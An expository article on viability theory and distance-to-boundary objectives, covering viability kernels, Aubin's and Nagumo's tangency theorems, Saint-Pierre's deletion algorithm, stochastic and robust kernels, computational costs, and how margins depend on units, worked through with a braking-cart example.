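# Viability theory and distance-to-boundary objectives for keeping an agent's state inside a safe region

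## The problem of staying inside a safe region

Viability theory is a branch of mathematics that studies systems that change over time, can be steered to some degree, and must always satisfy a set of conditions. Mathematicians use it to work out which starting points allow a system to satisfy those conditions indefinitely, and which choices along the way keep that possible. In *Viability Theory*, Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011) apply it to aircraft landing, small submarines, renewable resources and investment portfolios.

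A distance-to-boundary objective uses the same limits to measure how far the current state is from the edge of the permitted region. An agent (anything that chooses actions, such as a robot, a program or an animal) monitors this distance or tries to increase it, roughly as a driver watches the gap to the car in front. The gap is useful to watch, but it doesn't account for speed, and ten metres that would be safe at walking pace is dangerous at motorway speed.

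### States, actions and rewards

A simple example illustrates most of the terms. The owner of a house is away in winter, and a controller switches an electric heater on and off to keep the water pipes from freezing.

A system's *state* is everything one has to know about it now to work out what it can do next. The state of a heated room includes the radiator's temperature as well as the air's, because a hot radiator goes on warming the room after the current stops. Choosing the state is harder than it sounds. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) needed four variables to describe a cyclist keeping balance, without yet including the rider's nerves, muscles and joints: the angle of the handlebars, the sideways speed of the points where the wheels touch the road, the sideways offset between those points and the rider's centre of gravity, and the rider's lean. If one is left out, the same values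 of the other three can precede either a recovery or a fall.

An *action* is what the agent can choose at a given moment, here "on" or "off". Engineers usually call it a *control*. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state, or its probabilities if chance plays a part, from the present state and action. For example, a cold house with the heater off gets colder. A *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states and actions, such as the record of one night. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, for each state, such as "on below 8 degrees, off otherwise".

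Reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, adds a *reward*. This is a number that the agent receives at each step, for instance minus the price of the electricity used in that hour. In the standard setting, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set out compactly, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

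R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and the *discount factor* γ is a number between zero and one. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one, and a reward fifty steps away for about half of one percent. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite. It also makes the distant future nearly weightless, whereas a condition that must hold forever gives the thousandth hour the same standing as the first.

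The *constraint set*, K, contains the states that violate no constraint at that moment. For the house, these are the states with the pipes above freezing. Everything outside K is the *failure set*. Because K depends only on the current moment, it includes a house at 1 degree on a January night with a broken heater, even though that house will soon leave it.

### Three kinds of objective

One possible objective for the controller is to *reach a target*, such as 20 degrees by seven in the morning, when the owner comes home. The task then ends, and the objective does not cover the rest of the day.

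The owner might instead want it to *maximise a sum of rewards*, trading comfort against cost over the whole winter. Good hours can then make up for bad ones, at a rate set by the reward.

The controller might instead have to *remain within limits*, for example by never letting the pipes freeze. This task has no end point, and no gain elsewhere can offset a violation, so savings in January don't make up for a burst pipe in February.

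The last objective leaves most of the controller's behavior open. A controller can hold the house at 5 degrees all winter, hold it at 20, or let it drift between the two, and all of these protect the pipes equally well. Aubin and Cellina (1982), in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, counted this freedom as an advantage over optimal control, the theory of steering a system to get the best score on some criterion. They argued that optimal control presupposes a decision maker in charge of the system, perfect knowledge of the future (the criterion depends on it), and a best course fixed once and for all at the start. They thought that economies, societies and evolving species meet none of these requirements and have no aims or targets, only the minimal need to stay "alive" by satisfying their constraints. The contrast is overdrawn for engineered systems, since the heater does have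 a designer and a controller can revise its plan as it goes. But a weaker version of the point about foresight still holds, because a controller must compare all the possible courses through the winter to find the best one, but only needs to know that some safe course remains to protect the pipes.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) discusses what artificial intelligence should aim at. Drawing on Ashby's later work, he argues that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within desirable limits, rather than reaching one state or increasing one quantity. He concludes that nobody can write a complete utility function (a single score for every possible outcome) for an open-ended world. This is a good description of goals, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone still has to list the variables, and any variable left off the list has no limits.

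A reward can sometimes express "stay within limits", even though many policies are equally acceptable. Skalse and Abate show that a set of policies is exactly the set of best policies for some reward if and only if it can be described by listing the allowed actions in each state. The "if" direction is easy to see, because a reward of zero for every allowed action and minus one for every other action makes the best policies exactly those that take only allowed actions.

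Staying within limits passes this test, at least when the dynamics are deterministic. Whether the system can stay within the limits after an action depends only on the current state and the action. So the acceptable policies are those that, in every state from which the system can stay within the limits, choose an action that keeps this possible.

Other requirements cannot be expressed as a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step and not on the history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) treats a task as a set of acceptable behaviours and proves that, for some such sets, no Markov reward works. For example, a country can have everyone drive on the left on every road, or on the right on every road, but it can't mix the two. Any Markov reward that makes both conventions optimal has to make left and right equally good on each road, which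 makes mixing them optimal too.

In principle, then, an ordinary reward can express the requirement never to leave the safe region. But writing that reward takes a list of the allowed actions, which nobody has at the start, and producing the list is most of the work. The requirement also poses a problem for learning because it is all-or-nothing, so a policy that freezes the pipes within the hour fails just as surely as one that freezes them after ten years. Skalse and Abate argue that a reward should rank the imperfect policies too, since a learning algorithm will seldom find a perfect one in a complex environment. The requirement alone doesn't rank them, but a distance to the boundary might, and this is a large part of its appeal.

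### From Ashby's limits to Aubin's theory

The idea that life can be described as staying inside a region goes back to W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Ashby wanted to define survival in measurable terms. He noted that a live horse and a dead one are both matter and energy, yet they "fetch quite different prices in the market".

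Every species has certain *essential variables*, closely linked to one another, which must stay within physiological limits. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one has little effect on him, but he soon dies if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30. An observer can find out which variables are essential by disturbing each one and watching whether the animal returns to normal or the deviations grow until it has turned into something very different. Survival means that the trajectory takes no essential variable outside its limits, and behaviour is adaptive if it keeps these variables inside them.

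Ashby applied this definition widely. Glucose in the blood should stay between about 0.06% and 0.18%. When it falls below about 0.07%, before it reaches the lower limit, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. When it climbs too high, insulin makes the liver take glucose out of the blood. An experienced cat keeps its skin at a bearable temperature by moving nearer to the fire as the flames sink and further away as they rise. Even a car's brakes fit the definition, since they keep the stress on the passengers' bones within bounds.

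To show that a machine could acquire such behaviour, Ashby built the homeostat, four linked units in which the position of each unit's magnet affected the other three. If a magnet swung about 45 degrees from its centre, a switch began stepping through electrical settings, with random values taken from a table, until the magnets settled. The four switches together offered 390,625 combinations. An ordinary automatic pilot with its connections reversed would keep tipping the aeroplane further over, whereas a homeostat would do so only until the tilt was large enough to trigger a change of settings. Ashby added that in a living animal the trigger has to lie well inside the fatal limits, because the change must happen before the animal dies.

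Four years later, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby linked survival to stability. He wrote that a mouse always survives a threat if the threat turns every living state of the mouse into another living state (passage reproduced in Inquiry Into Inquiry, *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 2*, 2019). The set of living states is then stable, meaning that its states lead only to other states in the set, so theorems about stable sets also apply to survival.

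McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, trace viability theory back to this picture and show that being inside the region now is little guarantee of staying there. They divide the starting states of a model organism into those that persist indefinitely and those that end in death. Their equations don't define any motion beyond the boundary, because the organism no longer exists there. Knowing where a system would settle in the long run is therefore not enough to tell whether it survives. An organism can be heading toward an equilibrium inside the region and die before it arrives, because its path crosses the boundary. Each state in their models has only one future, so the models don't address what the organism should do.

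Choice is where the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin comes in. By the account in Aubin and colleagues, viability theory began in 1976 as a translation into mathematics of the title of *Chance and Necessity*, a book by the biologist Jacques Monod. The translation takes one line:

x′(t) ∈ F(x(t)) and x(t) ∈ K.

Here x(t) is the state at time t and x′(t) is its velocity, the speed and direction in which it changes. The first half of the line is a *differential inclusion*, which means that the velocity belongs to a set F(x) of possible velocities. Several futures can therefore start from the same state, whereas an ordinary differential equation would assign exactly one velocity to each state. This range of possible velocities is the "chance" part, although it can equally represent deliberate choice, with one velocity for each available action. The second half is the "necessity" part, which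 requires the state to lie in K at every moment.

The sketch accompanying this formula shows two starting points inside K. Every path from the first leaves K in finite time, whatever the agent does. From the second, one path stays inside and another leaves, so the agent stays safe only if it chooses well. The *viability kernel* is the set of points in K from which at least one path stays inside forever.

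Both the biological idea and the mathematics behind viability theory predate it. Aubin and colleagues credit the biological idea to the physiologists Claude Bernard, for the constancy of the body's internal environment, and Walter Cannon, for homeostasis. For the mathematics, Berkovitz (1994), reviewing Aubin's 1991 monograph in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, cited papers by Bouligand, Marchaud and Zaremba from the 1930s. Viability theory changed the direction of the inquiry. It requires that the state never leave K and identifies the starting states that allow this, whereas the usual approach takes a starting state and predicts what will happen.

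### A cart and a wall

For example, a cart is d metres from a wall and rolls towards it at v metres per second. Its brake can reduce its speed by at most 2 metres per second each second. The constraint is that d never falls below zero.

The state is the pair (d, v), since the distance alone does not determine what can happen next. The action is the strength of the braking, u, anywhere from 0 to 2. While the cart is moving, the dynamics are

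d′ = −v, v′ = −u, with 0 ≤ u ≤ 2,

and once v reaches zero the cart stands still. This is a differential inclusion in miniature: for each state, F(d, v) contains one velocity for every permitted value of u. The constraint set K consists of all states with d ≥ 0, at any speed whatever, and the failure set of those with d < 0. A policy says how hard to brake at each distance and speed.

Suppose two such carts are 10 metres from the wall, one rolling at 1 metre per second and the other at 20. Both are in the constraint set, and a gauge that measures the distance to the wall reads 10 metres for each. But the faster cart reaches the wall in about half a second, and in that time the brake can slow it by only about 1 metre per second. The gauge reading is accurate, but it doesn't show that the faster cart can't stop in time.

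The same two questions apply to any system with limits it must not cross, not only to carts. From which states can an agent still stay within the limits? And can the agent's distance from those limits, suitably measured, guide its actions?

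## The viability kernel: states from which staying safe is possible

The exact definition of the viability kernel is simplest when time moves in steps. At each step the system is in a state x, the agent picks an action u, and the system moves to the state f(x, u). Let F(x) be the set of all next states that the available actions allow. A set S of states is a *viability domain* if every state in S has at least one next state that is also in S:

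F(x) ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every x in S.

The viability kernel of K, written Viab(K), is the largest closed viability domain inside K (a closed set contains its own boundary). *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) uses this definition to keep miniature race cars on a track.

The formal definition picks out the same states as the informal description, "at least one path stays inside K forever". If a path from x never leaves K, then neither does the rest of that path from any later point, so the states along it form a viability domain. Conversely, an agent in a viability domain can always step to a state in that domain, so it can stay there forever. An agent that knows the kernel can therefore stay safe indefinitely by checking only that each next state is in the kernel, without planning further ahead.

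In continuous time a state has possible velocities instead of possible next states, so x′(t) ∈ F(x(t)), and the kernel is again the largest closed viability domain inside K. In *Smallest Lyapunov Functions of Differential Inclusions*, Aubin (1988) proved that for well-behaved F this set exists and consists exactly of the starting points from which at least one solution stays in K. He also concluded that from a state outside the kernel, every solution leaves K after a finite time, so the agent can delay its exit but not prevent it. The agent also can't enter the kernel before leaving K, because it could then follow a safe path from there and stay in K forever, which would mean it had started in the kernel.

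As *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) points out, the viability kernel corresponds to the maximal controlled invariant set in control theory and to the winning region of a safety game, which a player wins by never entering a bad state.

### The kernel of the braking cart

The cart from the previous section rolls towards a wall at v metres per second, and its brake takes off at most 2 metres per second each second. Under full braking it stops after v/2 seconds. Its average speed in that time is v/2, so it covers v/2 × v/2 = v²/4 metres, and any softer braking takes it further. For a cart approaching the wall, then,

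Viab(K) = { (d, v) : d ≥ v²/4 }.

A cart 5 metres from the wall and moving at 6 metres per second needs 9 metres to stop. Its brake works and it violates no constraint yet, but it can't avoid crashing. Even if it brakes fully now, it hits the wall one second later at 4 metres per second. Of the two carts that were 10 metres away, the one moving at 1 metre per second needs 25 centimetres to stop, and the one moving at 20 metres per second needs 100 metres.

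The kernel depends on both the agent and its surroundings. If the braking limit is b instead of 2, the kernel's edge is d = v²/(2b). A wet floor lowers b, which shrinks the kernel but leaves K unchanged.

The kernel also depends on which control strategies are allowed. In *A Method to Construct Viability Kernels for Nonlinear Control Systems*, Turriff and Broucke (2009) analyze a system whose controller must choose one of two settings, +1 or −1, and hold it. The +1 setting slows the system by one unit per second, and the safe states are those with distance at least v²/2, bounded by the cart's parabola for a brake of strength one. But at some points on that parabola, the −1 setting slows the system about three times as hard. A controller that may switch between the settings can therefore stay safe from some states with distance less than v²/2.

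### Which way the velocities point

In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo found a way to check that a set is a viability domain using only the velocities, which avoids the impractical task of following every trajectory forever. As Aubin (1999) explains in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, the velocity at each state of the set must be "tangent" to the set.

Picture an arrow at every state, showing where the system is heading. Well inside the set the arrow may point anywhere, since a short enough move in any direction stays inside. On the edge it may point inwards or along the edge, but not outwards. At a corner, the allowed directions narrow to a wedge. The exact version uses the *contingent cone* T_K(x), which contains a direction w if

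lim inf (h → 0⁺) dist(x + hw, K) / h = 0.

In words, there are arbitrarily small steps h in the direction w after which the new point's distance from K is negligible compared with h. This allows directions tangent to a curved edge of K, even though a straight step in such a direction can end slightly outside K.

Nagumo's theorem applies to systems with one velocity f(x) at each state, where f is continuous and K is, for instance, open or closed. At least one solution from every state in K stays in K for some positive time if and only if f(x) lies in T_K(x) for every x in K. Aubin and Cellina add that if K is also closed and f is bounded, at least one solution from every state in K stays there forever.

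Aubin's viability theorem extends this to agents with a choice. Only one of the available velocities has to pass the test:

F(x) ∩ T_K(x) ≠ ∅ for every x in K.

Under the theorem's assumptions, this holds if and only if every state in K has a solution that never leaves K. The theorem requires K to be closed and each F(x) to be nonempty and compact (closed and bounded), as is usual for a brake or motor of finite power. Velocities may grow at most linearly with the size of the state, which excludes systems that run off to infinity in finite time, as x′ = x² does. F must also be *upper semicontinuous*, meaning that at states close enough to x, every available velocity is close to one available at x. Each F(x) must also be convex, so if two velocities are available, every weighted average of them is too.

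The theorem fails without convexity. Suppose a point on a line must move left at speed one when it is to the right of zero and right at speed one when it is to the left, with both velocities available at zero itself. If K is the whole line, every direction passes the tangency test, but no trajectory can start at zero. The point can't move right, because only the leftward velocity is available to the right of zero, and the same problem arises on the left. It can't stay still either, because F doesn't contain a velocity of zero. Adding the mixtures of −1 and +1 makes zero velocity available, so the point can stay where it is. An engineer can get nearly the same effect by switching very fast between the two velocities.

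On the cart the test takes a line or two. At the wall, where d = 0, a moving cart has d′ = −v, which points through the wall however hard it brakes. K fails the test there, so K is not its own kernel. On the parabola, the spare distance d − v²/4 changes at the rate

−v + uv/2 = −v(1 − u/2).

This is negative for every braking strength u below 2, and zero for u = 2. Full braking moves the state exactly along the edge until the cart comes to rest against the wall, while anything softer pushes it out of the kernel. (The rule that the cart simply stands still at v = 0 is an abrupt change that breaks upper semicontinuity. Making v ≥ 0 a constraint, and letting the controller release the brake at standstill, gives the same kernel without the jump.)

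### Viable actions and the time left

The test also tells the agent what to do. Maderner (1991), in *Regulation of Control Systems under Inequality Constraints*, defines the *regulation map*, which lists for each state the actions whose velocity lies in the contingent cone:

R(x) = { u ∈ U(x) : f(x, u) ∈ T(x) },

where U(x) is the set of actions available at x. If T is the cone of the kernel, R(x) contains the viable actions. For the cart, these are all braking strengths from 0 to 2 while it is strictly inside the parabola, and only full braking once it is on the edge.

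Maderner was dissatisfied with this map because it lets a system run towards the border at "full steam". The cart may coast up to the parabola, but it must brake fully the instant it gets there. At 6 metres per second, a delay of a tenth of a second carries the cart 60 centimetres further and makes the crash certain. Maderner instead ties the permitted speed of approach to the remaining gap, an idea also central to barrier functions.

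Two systems can have the same kernel and still leave their controllers very different amounts of freedom. In *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) modelled a runner as a mass bouncing on a springy leg. The state is the height at the top of each hop, as a share of the total energy, and the action is the angle at which the leg lands. The runner fails if its body hits the ground or it reverses direction. They computed the result of each hop for an 800 by 800 grid of heights and angles, once for a leg with an ordinary spring and once for a jointed leg whose stiffness changes as it bends. The two kernels were the same, but the jointed leg had many more viable combinations of height and angle. The extra combinations matter for a learning controller because it will get the angle slightly wrong. In the worst case, every state has exactly one viable action, so even a kernel that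 covers all of K gives no protection against a small mistake.

Outside the kernel, what remains is time. The *exit time* of a state is the longest time for which a system starting there can stay in K, and it is infinite exactly on the kernel. For a cart that must crash, full braking delays the crash longest, and solving d = vt − t² gives

exit time = (v − √(v² − 4d)) / 2.

At 6 metres per second, the exit time is 1 second from 5 metres away, 2 seconds from 8 metres and 2.9 seconds from 8.99 metres, but it is infinite from 9 metres. Every finite exit time at this speed is under 3 seconds, so a large exit time does not indicate that the kernel is near. *Viability and Capturability Properties of Evolutionary Systems* shows that exit times are semicontinuous under the conditions that suit viability, so states close to a given state can have far shorter exit times, but not far longer ones.

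### Finding the kernel by deletion

The cart has a formula because it is simple. For most systems, people compute the kernel with an algorithm by Patrick Saint-Pierre, which works by elimination. It starts with all of K, deletes every state that has no next state in the set, and repeats this on what is left until a round deletes nothing. In symbols,

K⁰ = K, Kⁿ⁺¹ = { x ∈ Kⁿ : F(x) ∩ Kⁿ ≠ ∅ }.

Take a constraint set of six states, A to F, with the following moves.

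| State | Possible next states | Deleted in round |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | never |
| B | A, C | never |
| C | D, E | 3 |
| D | E | 2 |
| E | outside K | 1 |
| F | F, outside K | never |

The first round removes only E, because its one move leads out of K. D stays because E was still in the set when that round began, but the second round removes D because it no longer has a move to a state in the set. The third round removes C, since neither of its two moves now leads to a state in the set. The fourth round removes nothing, so the kernel is {A, B, F}.

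Both moves from C lead to states that violate no constraint, so an agent that looks one step ahead, or even two, finds nothing wrong. The round in which a state is removed is also its exit time in steps: an agent at C is outside after at most three moves, and an agent at E after one. Stopping the algorithm early therefore leaves in some states from which the agent can stay safe for a while but not forever. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* has a similar problem because it builds the set of losing states backwards from the failure set, and a move that avoids all the losing states found so far can still lead to a violation later.

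Deletion never removes a state of the kernel, because each such state has a next state in the kernel, which is also still in the set. When the deletions stop, every remaining state has a next state that also remains, so the remaining set is a viability domain, and it is the largest one. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines the kernel as the greatest fixed point of the deletion step, meaning the largest set that the step leaves unchanged. The kernel can be empty, in which case no policy can keep the agent safe. This possibility becomes serious for agents with open-ended goals. The paper also proposes the number of states in the kernel as a measure of how far something maintains itself as an agent. That number is hard to compare between systems, because describing the same situation in finer detail produces more states.

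### Sets that are easy to confuse with the kernel

The same six states separate the kernel from several related sets.

| Set | Condition for a state to belong | States |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint set | It violates no constraint now | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| Viability kernel | Some course of action stays in K forever | A, B, F |
| Invariance kernel | Every course of action stays in K forever | A |
| Capture basin of A | Some course reaches A without leaving K first | A, B |
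| Capture basin of E | Some course reaches E without leaving K first | B, C, D, E |
| Basin of attraction of A, if the policy moves from B to C | That policy leads to A | A |

The invariance kernel matters when nobody can count on the right choice being made. In *Viability and Capturability*, Aubin (2011) uses it for systems driven by influences he calls tyches, which no actor controls and which follow no known statistics. If a cart's driver might never brake, the invariance kernel contains only the states in which the cart is already standing still.

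A capture basin suits a task that ends when the agent reaches its target. State E can be the target of such a task, even though the agent must leave K on the next step. An agent at F can stay in K forever but never reach A. Neither the capture basin nor the viability kernel contains the other, so proving that a robot can reach its goal safely doesn't show that it can remain safe afterwards.

People more often confuse the kernel with a basin of attraction, because control engineers commonly make a system safe by making it settle somewhere. A basin of attraction is defined for fixed dynamics, with the policy already chosen, so it changes when the policy does. If the policy instead moves the state from B to A, the basin of A is {A, B}. Heim and Spröwitz found that when the runner's leg always lands at the same angle, the model settles into a steady gait only for a narrow range of angles and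 heights. Choosing the angle again at each hop lets it keep running from many more states.

Viability also doesn't require that the system be able to come to rest. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), a study of robot control, notes that an earlier method for robot arms treated the kernel as the set of states from which the arm can approach an equilibrium, while viability requires only that the constraints hold indefinitely. The difference may be slight for an arm or for the cart. It matters more for an aeroplane that has to stay in the air, which has no state of rest but can circle for as long as its fuel lasts.

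### When something else also pushes

So far only the agent has influenced the next state. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, study a tiny system that shows how much changes when something else can push as well. The allowed states are −1, 0 and 1, and the next state is

x + u + w.

The agent chooses u as either +1 or −1, so it can't stand still. The disturbance w is −1, 0 or +1.

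With no disturbance, all three states are in the kernel, because the agent can alternate between 0 and 1. If an opponent chooses w and the agent sees it before acting, the agent can cancel every push by moving the other way, so all three states are still safe. Liniger and Lygeros call the set of states that are safe in this case the *discriminating kernel*. If the agent has to act first, state 0 is unsafe, because whichever way the agent steps, the opponent can push it further that way and out of the safe region. States −1 and 1 are then unsafe too, because the agent has to step back to 0 and the opponent can leave it there. The set of safe states in this case, the *leadership kernel*, is empty, even though the possible pushes are the same.

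*Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) sets a similar requirement. A state is in its *robust viability kernel* only if, from that state, the same strategy satisfies the constraint in every scenario the model allows. The strategy can respond to the state as it changes.

Worst-case demands of this kind can seem excessive if large pushes are rare. Doyen and De Lara therefore let w be random, with a 1% chance of a push in each direction and a 98% chance of none. They define the *stochastic viability kernel* by a time limit T and a confidence level β. It contains the states from which some policy satisfies the constraints up to T with probability at least β. To compute it, they work backwards from the end. Let P_t(x) be the best achievable chance of staying within the limits from time t up to T. It is zero for states outside K, and for states inside K

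P_T(x) = 1, and P_t(x) = max over u of the expected value of P_{t+1}(next state).

The kernel contains the starting states from which the chance of staying safe is at least β. In the three-state system only state 0 is risky, and the agent is there about every other step. On each visit there is a 1% chance that a push carries it out of the safe region, so its chance of staying safe for 40 steps from state 0 is about 82%. (Doyen and De Lara give 67%, but their calculation lets the system stay at 0 when nothing pushes it, which neither action allows.) Over 400 steps the chance falls to about 13.5%.

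This makes the "forever" in the original definition very demanding for systems with randomness. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) applies the kernel to reinforcement learning and keeps the strict requirement that a state belongs only if some policy avoids failure at all times with probability one. Under this requirement, the kernel is again empty for the three-state system, as it is for any system in which every policy carries at least some fixed risk of failure at each step, however small. Such systems have a useful safe set only if the time horizon is limited or the disturbances are bounded.

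### What computation costs

In a continuous system K contains infinitely many states, so no computer can carry out the deletions directly. Saint-Pierre's method replaces them with a grid, and *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) outlines the procedure:

1. Choose a short time step and turn the velocities at each state into jumps.
2. Lay a grid of points over K.
3. Enlarge the landing area of each jump slightly, because a jump almost never lands exactly on a grid point.
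4. Delete the grid points with no landing point in the set, and repeat until nothing changes.

If K is bounded, the grid is finite, so the deletions must stop. For a well-behaved system, the result approaches the true kernel as the time step and grid spacing shrink to zero. This convergence depends on the link between the jumps and the original velocities. Aubin warns in a 2011 chapter that a discrete-time model can look like a continuous one and behave quite differently. Under x′ = rx(1 − x), a standard model of population growth, every solution that starts between 0 and 1 stays there. Under the similar-looking xₙ₊₁ = rxₙ(1 − xₙ), with r above 4, solutions from almost every starting point in that interval eventually leave it, and the kernel is a Cantor set, a set of points with gaps at every scale.

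At any finite grid spacing, the computed set is only approximate, and it may include states from which the agent cannot stay safe. Enlarging the landing areas has the same effect as giving the agent a small helpful push at every step. A cart 8.9 metres from the wall at 6 metres per second must crash, but on a half-metre grid the nearest point is at 9 metres, which is safe. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* describes the computed set as generally too large. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) reports that for discrete-time systems, the computed set may neither contain the true kernel nor lie inside it.

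Liniger and Lygeros deal with this by treating the rounding error as an adversarial disturbance. If two states differ by at most r, and one step can stretch a difference by at most a factor L, then the error after the step is at most Lr. They add a disturbance of up to that size to the car's dynamics and compute the discriminating kernel. Every state in the cell around a grid point in this kernel then has an action that leads to another such cell.

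The cautious kernel took much longer to compute. Liniger and Lygeros's planning model has four variables: two for position, one for direction and one for the speed and turning mode. With grid points 4 centimetres apart on a track 37 centimetres wide, the grid had about 65 million points, and computing the kernel took 5 hours for the ordinary version and 43 hours for the cautious one. On a finer grid of 157 million points, the times were 12 hours and more than four and a half days. With the kernel computed in advance, the car's planner could discard hopeless paths at once, and its typical computing time fell from 44 milliseconds to about 1. Mean lap times also improved, from 8.77 seconds to between 8.39 and 8.60. Liniger and Lygeros conclude that the cautious kernel produces a safer driving style, but their simulated violation counts don't support this. In 10,000 time steps, the car was off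 the track 0 and 3 times with the ordinary kernel, and 1 and 6 times with the cautious one.

Grids become difficult to use beyond about four variables. A grid with 100 values for each of n variables has 100ⁿ points, so the cart, with two variables, needs ten thousand points and a system with four needs a hundred million. A robot arm with six joints has twelve variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and would need 10²⁴ points. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 4 for the cart and by 4,096 for the arm. Heim and Spröwitz report that faster algorithms can approximate the kernel for special classes of system with six to ten variables.

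Another way round the problem is to search for the edge of the kernel instead of computing the whole kernel. *VBOC* (2023) does this for robot arms. According to *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, the method fixes the arm's position and a random direction of motion, then finds the greatest speed from which the arm can still satisfy its constraints. For the cart, this means fixing d = 9 and finding v = 6. Repeating the search for many positions and directions gives points on the edge, from which a program can learn the rest. *Towards safe and optimal flight* (2026) applies the method to a multirotor drone and aims for an approximation that lies inside the true kernel. This rules out some manoeuvres the drone could have survived, but if the approximation does lie inside the kernel, it contains no state from which a crash is unavoidable.

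## What distance to the boundary measures

A *margin*, written g, is a function of the present state that is positive inside the constraint set K and negative outside it. The simplest choice is the *signed distance*, the straight-line distance to the boundary of K, with a minus sign for states outside K. For a robot that must not touch the walls of a room, the signed distance is the gap to the nearest wall. The positive values give a warning before a violation. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) defines the failure set by a function that is zero at every state without a violation. An agent that monitored only that function would see zero until the collision.

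An agent can steer by the margin's *gradient*, the direction in which the margin grows fastest. Inside K, if p is the boundary point nearest to x,

∇g(x) = (x − p) / ‖x − p‖.

The gradient of the distance to the boundary is an arrow of length one that points directly away from the nearest boundary point, p. A robot that backs one metre straight away from the nearest wall therefore gains one metre of margin, as long as that wall stays the nearest. Borrelli, Follet and Thibert (2026), in *Submanifolds of class $C^{1,\alpha}$ and sets with positive $\mu$-reach*, give the formula for this gradient and note that distance to a set has an ordinary gradient exactly where the nearest point is unique.

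### The edge of the constraint set and the edge of the kernel

For the braking cart, the boundary of K is the line d = 0. The signed distance is simply d, and its gradient is (1, 0), which has no speed component. The margin therefore changes at the rate

g′ = 1 × (−v) + 0 × (−u) = −v.

The rate at which the margin shrinks does not depend on the braking strength u. At 6 metres per second, the margin shrinks by 6 metres per second whether the cart coasts or brakes fully, because the brake changes the speed at once and the distance only later. An agent that picks the action with the best immediate effect on this margin therefore has no reason to brake. One remedy is to score a state by the smallest margin on its future trajectory instead of its present margin.

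Another option is to measure the distance to the edge of the kernel, which *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) calls the largest safe set. A cart 10 metres from the wall at 6 metres per second needs 9 metres to stop, so it has 1 metre to spare, and a push that raised its speed to 6.4 metres per second would make hitting the wall unavoidable. If position in metres and speed in metres per second are plotted on two axes, the nearest point on the kernel's edge is 0.31 away, almost entirely in the direction of higher speed. The gradient of this distance does have a speed component, so it favours braking.

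Mesmoudi, Alvarez and colleagues (2014), in *Coupling geometric analysis and viability theory for system exploration*, applied the idea to ripening Camembert. Because the cheese has to reach a target mass, temperature and respiration rate, they measured the distance to the edge of a capture basin rather than of a viability kernel. If a sudden shock is smaller than this distance, the cheese can still reach the target. The nearest boundary point gives the size and direction of the smallest shock that would put the target out of reach.

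This distance measures tolerance to shocks, and a state with no tolerance can still be safe. A cart that brakes fully along the parabola is at zero distance from the kernel's edge the whole way, yet it stops just at the wall. A large kernel also doesn't guarantee a large distance. Mesmoudi and colleagues warn that sets of equal volume can have very different shapes. For example, a 10 by 10 square and a 1 by 100 strip have the same area, but the centre of the square is 5 from the edge, while no point in the strip is more than 0.5 from it.

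### The order of two states can depend on the units

The cart's margin of 0.31 mixes metres with metres per second. With speed in kilometres per hour, the same cart is 0.76 from the edge, and the nearest edge point lies more in the direction of losing distance than of gaining speed. Changing the units changes both the size of the margin and the direction of its gradient, but the cart is in the same danger as before.

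The choice of units can change which of two states looks safer. Suppose a robot's energy must stay between 0 and 100% and its temperature must not exceed 40 °C. State P has 5% energy at 30 °C, and state Q has 50% energy at 37 °C.

| State | Energy margin | Temperature margin | Nearest margin, using °C | Nearest margin, using °F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 10 °C (18 °F) | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 50 | 3 °C (5.4 °F) | 3 | 5.4 |

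P looks safer than Q in Celsius but less safe in Fahrenheit. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* that each margin has the unit of its own quantity, so a minimum or maximum over margins with different units compares values that aren't comparable. They suggest dividing by known operating bounds. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives the example of a car that must either keep its speed below 50 for ten seconds or bring its engine above 2,700 revolutions per minute within thirty seconds. If the speed never exceeds 5, the speed margin is 45, which is close to its maximum of 50 but looks small beside engine margins in the thousands.

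Dividing by a range removes the dependence on Celsius or Fahrenheit, but someone still has to choose the range. If the temperature range is 40 degrees Celsius wide, Q's margin is 7.5% of it, and Q ranks above P, whose energy margin is 5%. If the range is 100 degrees wide, Q's margin is 3%, and P ranks higher. The ranking therefore depends on the lowest temperature included in the range, although neither robot is near it.

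The choice of scale must be justified by something other than geometry, and there are at least three candidates. One is *time to failure*. If energy can fall by at most half a percent per minute and temperature can rise by at most 1 °C per minute, P has at least 10 minutes before it reaches a limit and Q has at least 3. These times don't depend on the temperature unit, which cancels because it appears in both the margin and the rate.

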